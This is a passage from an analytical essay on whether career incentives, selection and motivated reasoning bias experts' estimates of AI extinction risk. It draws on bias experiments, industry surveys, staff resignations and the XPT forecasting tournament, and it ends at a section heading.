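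The real effect could be larger, because a few words on a questionnaire are a weak substitute for a client who pays the firm every year. These auditors were also unusually wary. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, nobody paid them for accuracy, and some may have answered as they thought a company's auditor should, so we can't be sure that their beliefs changed.

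A second experiment, with 112 people who were not professionals, separated public statements from private beliefs. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a company, each with an adviser. After advising in public, the advisers wrote down what they thought the company was worth. Only the experimenters saw this figure, and advisers earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an estimate by a panel of professors. The professors' estimate was $14 million. Sellers' advisers wrote $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers wrote $9.8 million.

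The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. These estimates add up to about $1 million, but the gap between the two groups' valuations was nearly $8 million. If AI experts are similar, an expert who admits that her job may have affected her estimate and corrects for the effect she notices could still leave most of the bias in place.

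How the advisers were paid mattered less than which side they advised. Some received a fixed fee, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for more business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on their private valuations, but with 56 advisers in six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Chen and Gesche (2017) did find that advisers who earned a commission for recommending a risky investment chose it for themselves 17 percentage points more often. Still, in the valuation experiment, even advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients, so removing a financial interest may not remove the bias.

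Anchoring may also have contributed, because the advisers had seen their clients' public valuations before writing down their own. After controlling for those public valuations, Moore and colleagues still found that the advisers' own valuations depended on which side they were advising.

### Hoping that bad news is false

Auditors and debaters have someone to please or persuade, but people may also distort their beliefs only to feel better, which is called wishful thinking. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this with tasks that involved no arguments. In one task, participants saw a striped pattern for a fraction of a second and said whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds, a left-leaning pattern meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a right-leaning one did. Their answers could not affect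 the shock, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

Participants were worse at identifying patterns that threatened them with a shock or a loss of money. Across four experiments with 1,114 people, they correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points in the experiment with shocks to nearly 17 in one with losses. Prior beliefs and one-sided arguments cannot explain the gap, because the threatening pattern changed from round to round.

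Engelmann and colleagues predict the gap with a simple model in which people trade comfort against accuracy:

*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here *W* is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how much the person suffers from dread, *q* is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, *Z* is how bad the shock is, *M* is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the difficulty of deceiving oneself, which increases when patterns are clearer. The model correctly predicts that people are more wishful when patterns are harder to see. It also predicts more wishful thinking when the possible loss is larger, but raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 had no significant effect.

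It is uncertain whether this carries over to judgements about the future. When participants stood to gain money instead of losing it, they became slightly pessimistic. Earlier research on hopes was also mixed. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people lean towards what they want when they predict an outcome, but not when they state a probability. That would make wishful thinking less of a concern for a survey that asks for percentages. But in Engelmann's experiment with shocks, people's stated confidence was about as biased as their left-or-right answers.

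### Sponsors and employers

Studies of real professions cover actual careers, which laboratory experiments can't reproduce, but they don't isolate a motive. Babcock and Loewenstein review a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the same self-serving pattern in pay negotiations. But negotiators may overstate their case deliberately, and people with strong views on teachers' pay may be more likely to choose to work for the union or the board.

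Drug trials are the best-known example. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. They did no worse than the others on most standard checks of trial quality.

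Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found that about 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's drug. Drug A did better than drug B in trials sponsored by A's maker and worse in trials sponsored by B's. Companies could get better results without bias by sponsoring trials of the drugs most likely to work, but that can't explain these contradictory results. A sponsor can produce them by choosing a poor dose of the rival drug or leaving bad results unpublished, and neither requires any researcher to deceive himself. The clearest sign of biased judgement in the Lundh review is that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, though even this may have been deliberate.

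Employers can reward biased forecasts, as the careers of financial analysts show. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts who forecast company earnings between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their colleagues also did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm was helping to sell.

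These rewards could fill the best firms with optimists without changing any analyst's mind. Analysts could also learn to publish higher forecasts than they believe. So although the study is some of the clearest evidence that careers can reward optimism, it provides little evidence about whether analysts come to believe their own forecasts. The debating experiment suggests that some would, since they spend their days defending those forecasts.

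### Being wrong in company

Career concerns can also push forecasters towards each other, whatever their employers want. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why a manager might copy a colleague while privately disagreeing. Able managers often agree because they tend to notice the same real signals, while less able managers see only noise and agree by chance. Employers therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability.

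A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are able and the rest guess between two outcomes. The able forecasters all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. An employer watches two forecasters, assumes both are honest, and works out the chance that one of them, Anna, is able.

| | Anna agreed with her colleague | Anna disagreed |
|---|---|---|
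| Anna was right | 65% | 53% |
| Anna was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone ruins Anna's reputation, while being wrong together barely hurts it. Even being right alone helps her less than being right together. If the outcome never becomes known, as with extinction, the employer can judge her only by whether she agreed. The chance that she is able is then 60% if she agreed and 33% if she didn't, so agreeing is better for her reputation.

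This is reputational herding. Unlike someone in an informational cascade, Anna would imitate her colleague even if her own evidence was better. She is reporting strategically, at least at first, although she may come to believe the forecast once she has to defend it.

Some forecasters have a reason to stand out. If 19 economists forecast 2% growth and a newspaper will praise whoever comes closest, a twentieth who also says 2% can expect at most a twentieth of the praise. If she says 4%, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be above 3%, she has a one-in-ten chance of getting all of it, so she does better by publishing a number she considers unlikely. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found that forecasters at the firms with most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

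The balance between these incentives seems to change over a career. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) studied many years of economists' forecasts collected by *Business Week*. As economists became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from everyone else's and became less accurate, so their willingness to disagree with the field was not a sign that they knew better. A young economist may fear being wrong alone, while a famous one can survive it and may profit from the attention. Older economists might also just be more stubborn or out of touch.

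### How large is the effect, and does paying for accuracy remove it?

Most of the professional effects are modest. The company's auditors approved its accounts 1.4 times as often as the investor's auditors did. Sponsored trials reached favourable conclusions 1.3 times as often as others. The debaters' probabilities differed by 7 points, which near 50% means their odds differed by a factor of about 1.3. These ratios measure different things, so their similarity is partly luck. The hired advisers differed more, with one side valuing the company at 1.8 times as much as the other.

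If a career shifted AI-risk estimates as much as a debating side shifted the debaters' beliefs, two experts who would otherwise both say 10% might say 9% and 11%. That difference is tiny compared with the 160-fold gap in the adversarial collaboration. But many experts have spent 15 years on their side, compared with the debaters' 15 minutes, and no experiment shows whether the effect keeps growing or levels off.

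Larger rewards for accuracy did little in most of these experiments.

| Task | Reward for accuracy | Bias with small reward | Bias with large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters judging facts | €5 or €50 | 7.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Debaters judging other debates | €5 or €50 | 9.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Patterns that threatened a loss | £0.10 or £8 | 16.6 points | 17.0 points |

Only the change in the second row looks large, and it was not statistically significant. The rewards may have been too weak to test the idea properly. Debaters competing for €50 gave less accurate answers than the judges, who had no side, but this cost them only about €2 each on average. A fund manager can lose far more by fooling herself. But people can't correct a bias they don't notice, however much they stand to lose, and the hired advisers noticed only about an eighth of their own bias.

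Higher rewards did reduce wishful thinking in one of Engelmann's experiments. Participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common, so they could count the dots. Those who worked harder for £10 than for £0.05, and became more accurate, also became less wishful. In the other tasks, participants offered more money took longer and said they concentrated harder, but their perception was no more accurate and they were just as biased. Rewards seem to reduce the bias only when extra effort gives people clearer evidence, and experts estimating the risk of extinction from AI can't get such evidence by counting.

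## Which way do career incentives push estimates of AI risk?

It is often unclear which way career incentives push an AI expert's estimate of risk. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to believe that its systems will become very powerful, because that would make his shares valuable, and this belief would raise his estimate. He also has a reason to believe that the systems won't kill anyone, because he helps to build them, and that belief would lower it.

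The other groups that argue about AI risk have reasons on both sides too.

| Group | Reasons to favour a high estimate | Reasons to favour a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employees with equity | Dangerous systems are powerful systems, which could make their shares valuable | A halt to AI development would hurt their shares, and nobody likes to think that their work endangers people |
| Laboratory leaders | Warnings make their products sound powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more | Alarm could bring bans, lawsuits and resignations |
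| Safety researchers on grants | Their funding, status and sense of purpose depend on the danger | Extreme claims may put off cautious funders |
| Academic AI researchers | Warnings attract press attention and safety funding | Colleagues respect scepticism, and public fear could harm their field |
| Public critics of extinction claims | A sceptic who changes sides makes news | Their reputations depend on the claims being wrong |

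An employee's incentives to overrate his company's progress and to underrate the danger could cancel out. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of sufficiently advanced AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, which makes 10% overall. An employee with both biases might put these chances at 80% and 12.5%, which also makes 10%. His overall estimate would look unbiased although both parts of it were wrong, so survey researchers would have to ask about each part to detect the biases.

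### Fear as advertising

The journalist Brian Merchant argued in 2023 that frightening talk about AI's power works as marketing for the companies that sell it. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that favored it. On this view, a company that warns about extinction is telling investors that its technology is enormously powerful and telling governments that only a few careful firms should be allowed to build it.

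The regulatory half of this accusation has some basis. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later the company stated that it had never advocated banning them, but it also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. It might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, so Anthropic could profit from the rule and still be right that it is necessary.

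Advertising is a poor explanation for experts' estimates in general. The median machine-learning author already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2016, years before anyone had a chatbot to sell. ESPAI also promises its respondents anonymity, so they can't use their answers to advertise.

The accusation is more plausible for company leaders, who speak in public and have the most to sell. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reports that the median expert expects much less AI progress than the leaders of frontier companies do. Salesmanship could explain that gap, but so could the leaders' access to models that outsiders haven't seen. These forecasts also concern AI progress rather than the risk of extinction.

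Some insiders accuse the companies of the reverse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that the two companies were downplaying how powerful their systems could become, the Los Angeles Times reported. An earlier open letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A company that wanted free publicity from its employees' fears would have little reason to keep them quiet, though confidentiality agreements also protect trade secrets.

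### Making a living from worry

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI risk researchers are paid to be doomers and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. His firm invests in AI companies, so readers could apply the same reasoning to his statements.

Money is probably the weakest part of this accusation. People who can do technical safety research can usually find other well-paid work, so few of them need the danger to be real to make a living. Grants might even favour moderate estimates. One long-standing member of the field has complained that its largest funder avoids anyone who might embarrass it in public, and that many of the field's founders could no longer get funding from it. If that is true, an ambitious researcher would do better to put the risk at 10% than at 95%.

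Status and meaning are harder to dismiss as incentives. In 2019, someone with a background in mathematics and computer science published an account of losing faith in AI risk. The writer had considered working on AI safety and came to believe that three mistakes had made it look worthwhile. One was a form of motivated reasoning. The writer's skills already offered money, enjoyment and respect, and a career spent preventing extinction would add the only thing missing, cosmic significance.

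Another mistake was anchoring. People describe the stakes of extinction, such as the number of future lives, with enormous powers of ten, but they describe its probability with ordinary percentages. Writing a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point feels absurd, so people keep their probabilities within a familiar range. The remaining mistake was language. The writer found that "self-driving car" suggests a machine with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests one that follows its makers' rules. The writer also found that no argument for AI risk stayed convincing once translated into the plainer vocabulary.

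The account is good evidence that the desire for significance can attract someone to AI risk, but much weaker evidence that this desire had distorted the writer's beliefs, because someone who has just changed their mind needs an explanation for having been wrong. The writer's new view isn't obviously sound either. The writer went on to suggest that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be below 10⁻⁵⁰, and justifying that number would require more certainty about the future of AI than anyone has about almost anything.

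Safety researchers' social surroundings could also reinforce high estimates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Someone whose friends, reviewers and employers all take the danger seriously may lose more respect by expressing doubt than by expressing alarm. One forecaster has described feeling social pressure to accept Nate Soares's argument that multiplying a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith did, biases the answer downwards. However, readers of the 2019 account thanked its writer and asked for more sceptical arguments, so the community does not always punish doubt.

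### Making a living from calm

People who worry about AI accuse those who don't of protecting their own income. The accusation fits an investor or executive whose fortune depends on selling AI without restrictions. Coxon makes a version of it in charging that companies downplay what they are building.

Career incentives don't explain the views of many of the best-known critics of extinction claims. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She objects that the extinction claims can't be proved wrong. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, is also quoted. He argues that assembling a virus takes the right parts in the right order at the right temperature,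 and that one mistake ruins it. Whether these arguments are sound doesn't depend on who pays the people making them.

Critics like Khlaaf may have different incentives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. If attention and funding are limited, people who work on those problems have a reason to hope the extinction claims are wrong. But they may also have chosen that work because they already thought the claims were wrong.

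For university researchers, the pressure may come mostly from colleagues. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI that could automate AI research. All the participants at frontier companies took the idea seriously and said their colleagues discussed it regularly. Academics had often given it little thought. They described a sceptical culture, formed by decades of broken promises about AI and by a peer-review system that rewards finding fault. Grace and colleagues found similar scepticism among conference authors in 2023, when 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A young academic in that environment might keep a high estimate to herself. The scepticism could also be good judgement, since the earlier promises did fail.

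### An explanation that fits everything

All of these accusations are easy to reverse. A safety researcher can be accused of protecting her funding if her estimate is high, and of wanting to look respectable if it is low. An AI company can be accused of advertising if it warns about extinction, and of hiding the danger if it doesn't. Similar accusations could be made just as easily about experts on nuclear war or climate change. When someone on an online forum attributed the XPT experts' high estimates to their need for job security, another reader made this objection.

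An explanation that could account for any estimate gets no support from the one we observe, so anyone who blames incentives should state beforehand which group will give higher estimates, and then check. Incentives may still have an effect, since the debaters and hired advisers in the experiments on motivated reasoning drifted towards their assigned sides.

### Industry and academia

If working for a company makes people dismiss the danger of AI, industry researchers should give lower risk estimates than academics, and if it makes them exaggerate the danger, they should give higher ones. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the median estimated probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both groups.

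Industry and academic researchers differed slightly in how likely they thought good outcomes were. On ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of superhuman AI, the median industry researcher gave 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, and the median academic gave 10%. For a merely good outcome, the medians were 30% and 25%. Both groups had medians of 15% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. People in industry may have come to believe in the benefits of what they build, or people who expect great benefits may be more likely to go into industry.

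Equal medians rule out only a large effect on estimates of extinction risk. Because so many people answer 5%, many estimates could change without changing the median. For example, if 40% of a group answered below 5%, 25% answered exactly 5%, and 35% answered above it, one person in seven could move from below 5% to above it and the median would still be 5%. This comparison would almost certainly miss an effect as small as that of debating on the debaters' beliefs.

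"Industry" is also a broad category. It includes people who work on search results or medical scans, and the value of their shares doesn't depend on whether anyone builds superhuman AI. If a tenth of the industry respondents worked at frontier companies and all of them doubled their estimates, the industry median would barely change.

The institute's panel covers more occupations, and *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. Most of the panel's early questions were about AI's progress and its effects on society, so this is only indirect evidence about extinction. The 2025 survey of experts' familiarity with AI safety also compared careers, but the chart that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes from it shows when people in each career think AGI should be built, if ever. That doesn't measure their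 risk estimates, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could still want to wait.

Safety specialists do give higher estimates, as Andreessen's accusation would predict. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25%, compared with 10% for the newest ESPAI. But estimates also vary widely among people who all work on AI risk. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the others. A need for the danger to be real can't explain that difference, because all the respondents shared that need.

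### Selection into a career

Suppose 1,000 young researchers read the same arguments. Afterwards, 200 put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%. Half of the worried researchers go into AI safety, along with 5% of the unworried ones, and nobody changes their mind again.

| | Worried (20%) | Unworried (1%) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 100 | 40 | 14.6% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 760 | 3.2% |

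In this example, the average safety researcher gives an estimate more than four times as high as the average for everyone else, although no one's career has affected their beliefs. A critic who surveyed both groups would find the kind of gap he would expect if salaries had distorted the researchers' judgement.

Selection at AI companies is more complicated, because worry about AI risk keeps some people away and gives others, such as Neel Nanda, a reason to stay. When someone as worried as Coxon resigns, the average risk estimate among the remaining staff falls, and if that person joins a safety organisation, its average may rise.

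Selection doesn't prove that a group is unbiased, because it may start the bias. A researcher who joins a safety organisation because she finds the danger slightly more plausible than her classmates do will then spend years hearing and making arguments for it. The debating experiments suggest that this could make her more convinced.

### Warnings that cost something

People often trust a warning more if it harms the person who gives it. How much more depends on how likely the warning would have been if there were no danger:

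likelihood ratio = P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

If a campaigner would warn the public with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.8 when it isn't, her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If an employee would lose a lot by speaking out, and would do so with probability 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't, his warning has a ratio of 4. A listener who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should move to about 11% after hearing only the campaigner, or to about 31% after hearing only the employee.

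The listener should also lower his estimate if either speaker says nothing. The campaigner's silence should lower it from 10% to about 5%, because she nearly always warns. The employee's silence should lower it only to about 7%, because the employee would probably have kept quiet anyway.

These probabilities are invented, and a ratio as high as 4 is hard to justify for AI risk. A costly warning shows that the speaker means it. Suppose that only people who believe in the danger would ever pay the price of speaking, and that the same fraction of them do so whether or not they are right. The fraction then cancels out, which leaves

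likelihood ratio = P(believes if the danger is real) / P(believes if it is not)

If half of all researchers would believe in a real danger and 30% would believe in an imaginary one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, however much the speaker gave up. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real would raise that to about 16%. Sacrifice can rule out strategic reporting, but a person who has fooled himself may give up as much as one who is right.

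How much we learn from a public resignation also depends on how many people could have resigned. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning with a public warning even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one does so is then over 99%, so learning that someone has resigned gives us almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations would be better evidence, as would the departure of a particular person whom we had expected to stay.

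Coxon's warning probably cost him money. NDTV reported that he resigned from Anthropic before his equity had vested. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk at OpenAI in 2024. The company threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused to sign. OpenAI withdrew the threat after Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in Vox, but his sincerity should be judged by what he expected to lose when he refused.

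It is hard to argue that either man was advertising his employer. That doesn't show that either judged the risk correctly, and a public resignation can bring attention, influence and a new career as well as losses. Days after Coxon left, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The change in his view is more informative than the fact that he was worried, which was predictable for someone who has worked on AI safety for years.

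### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Many of them would presumably earn less if development slowed, so the letter looks at first like a warning they gave against their own financial interest.

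But employees of OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter himself, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the blogger Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, and those without a strong opinion might have signed because everyone around them did. The list of signatories also doesn't show how many people read the letter and decided not to sign.

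The signatories' interests were mixed in another way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but believe that none of them can risk doing it alone. A company in that position would want a rule that binds its rivals if it feared a catastrophe, but it might also want one if it feared losing its lead. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving told Reuters the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop.

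The letter is therefore decent evidence that concern about the pace of AI is widespread inside the companies and that their leaders tolerate it. This counts against the idea that equity keeps employees from seeing danger. The letter is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, closer to the campaigner's warning than to the employee's, because signatories didn't have to give a probability. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%.

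### Following people through a change of job

The best way to separate selection from bias would be to ask the same people for estimates before and after their incentives change. The estimates should shift if incentives bias them, but not if people chose jobs that fit views they already held.

| Explanation | Before the new job | After the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Estimates already differ from those of people who will stay put | No further change |
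| Motivated reasoning | No difference needed | Public and private estimates both move in the direction that suits the job |
| Strategic reporting | No difference needed | Public estimates move, but private ones don't |
| Learning | No difference needed | Public and private estimates both move, in whichever direction the new information points |

Suppose that researchers about to join an AI company estimate AI risk at 8% on average, while similar researchers staying at a university estimate it at 12%. A year later, the averages are 6% and 13%. The original gap of 4 points can't be an effect of the new job, because it existed before the job began. The recruits' average fell by 2 points while the other group's rose by 1, so the job may account for a fall of 3 points. Investigators would have to collect the first estimates well before anyone started looking for a new job, in case a change of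 opinion prompted the move.

Comparing public estimates with confidential ones would reveal strategic reporting. Motivated reasoning and learning are harder to tell apart, since both change what people believe.

Share sales would help separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge, because an employee who sells her shares still knows as much about AI risk but has less financial motive to play it down. If her estimate rises after the sale, owning the shares had probably been lowering it. The most worried employees might sell the most, so it would be better to compare employees who barely qualified to sell with those who barely missed the cut-off, for example by joining the company a month too late. The same method would work for safety researchers whose grant applications narrowly succeeded or failed. Even if selling shares made no difference, salaries and loyalty might still affect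 employees' estimates.

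## Why did AI experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction?

For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts who had studied threats to humanity and superforecasters who had good records on questions that resolve within about two years. They argued for four months in 2022 and could earn money by persuading each other, but few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%.

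### How the tournament worked

Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters took part between June and October 2022. The question about extinction from AI was answered by 88 superforecasters, so the accounts that swap the two totals must be wrong.

The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to focus on at least 15. Participants worked through four stages, from forecasting alone to reading other teams' arguments. Each team summarised its members' arguments. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute paid participants for accuracy, which it had to define in an unusual way for distant dates, and gave prizes for good written explanations.

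| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from causes that aren't specific to AI.

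The groups also disagreed more about extinction than about lesser catastrophes. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that experts thought roughly 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, while superforecasters thought roughly 11% would. The teams' written arguments fit these rough figures. The question counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and several teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in deserts, small islands and remote forests. One team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

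### Predicting other people's answers

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, proposed adding intersubjective measures, which test how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. In the XPT, participants gave their own probability for each long-range question and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The institute rewarded those whose predictions of the other answers were closest. The hope is that forecasters can best predict other careful people's answers by working out what the evidence supports.

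People who scored well on this measure, called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of every risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median estimate of about 0.09% for extinction from AI by 2100, roughly a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of experts gave estimates closer to those of the superforecasters than to those of other experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

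This may not be a strong reason, because the superforecasters scored better only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been discussing forecasts with for years. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Also, a fifth of the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question is only about six people.

The results could also depend on how the score measures errors. Suppose everyone assumes that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 20% will guess 20% for the superforecasters and miss their median of 0.38% by almost 20 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 0.001% will miss by less than half a point. The second person would score better if errors were measured in percentage points, although neither has any insight into other people. If errors were measured as ratios, the first person would score better, because their guess is wrong by a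 factor of about 53 and the second person's by a factor of 380.

### Looking for confirmation

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and openly share their current estimates cannot go on disagreeing, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that four months of discussion changed so little if the participants were rational in this sense. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would come soon enough for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

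The participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Honest disagreement would also produce the first finding. Two people who study the same charts of AI progress will probably make similar forecasts for 2030, even if one thinks that machines better than humans at everything would try to take control and the other thinks they would remain tools. Their forecasts will differ only for years when such machines might exist. The XPT's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. The two groups were also about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy*, so neither seems to have been much worse informed about the near future.

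If people search for confirming evidence, their estimates should also move further apart as they collect more of it, but the XPT participants' estimates mostly stayed the same. The theory could also apply to people who aren't worried about AI. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% won't face an embarrassing result before 2100 either, and can just as easily remember the failed predictions about AI and forget the successful ones.

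The second finding is better evidence of bias because the most worried participants were wrong about something that can be checked, namely other people's recorded forecasts. They may have assumed that others were like them, or they may have overestimated how many people strong arguments would persuade. Either mistake could make someone too confident that a high estimate is normal. But misjudging what others think about AI doesn't show that a participant's own views on AI are wrong.

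### Who took part, and how hard they tried

The institute found many of its experts through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a leading danger. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from how the institute chose its experts.

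The size of this effect depends on how much more worried the meetup-goers were. Suppose people's estimates typically differ from their group's median by a factor of ten, and meetup-goers give estimates ten times as high as similar people who don't attend. The difference in attendance would then make the experts' median about twice the superforecasters'. If meetup-goers gave estimates a hundred times as high, the experts' median would be between four and five times the superforecasters'. Attendance alone probably can't explain the actual ratio of nearly eight, although the 42% covers experts on every subject and the share among AI experts may have been higher.

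The effect of dropout is harder to assess. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If every expert who left would have given a lower estimate than every expert who stayed, the median for the original group would be below the lowest estimate among those who stayed. Dropout could therefore in principle explain the entire gap, but there is no sign that the split was this extreme. One reader of the results suggested a milder version, in which experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. A simple check would be to compare the first forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed.

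Several participants later complained about the quality of the debate. One said that only about a third of his group joined in, and that one member believed humanity could not end unless God decided it. Others remembered people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and a forecaster who expected fewer than 100 more humans ever to live. Comments often went unanswered for more than a week. One participant had forgotten his reasoning by the time a reply came and had to rely on his notes.

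Carelessness could explain why people failed to persuade each other, but not why the experts' initial estimates were higher. Random mistakes would spread out both groups' answers without raising one group's median above the other's. The institute also found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

### Different starting points

When superforecasters have little direct evidence, they often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. One participating superforecaster, who was more worried than most, thought that many of the others had seen AI overhyped for decades and assumed the latest progress was more of the same. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Some teams made similar arguments in their written summaries, pointing out that AI has missed forecasts before and that its enthusiasts have a record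 of excessive optimism.

If the groups disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive, they should disagree less when both assume it does. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same extent.

| Extinction | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
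|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 (tournament forecasts of those who answered the later survey) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI would arrive may have made little or no difference to the superforecasters' estimate for 2100. The estimate appears to have more than quadrupled, but the later question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, and the answers (1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts) match the two groups' tournament medians for extinction from any cause. Adding another century made a larger difference, bringing the superforecasters' estimate to nearly half the experts'. Only about 23 experts answered, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that the groups disagree partly about when the danger comes.

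### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

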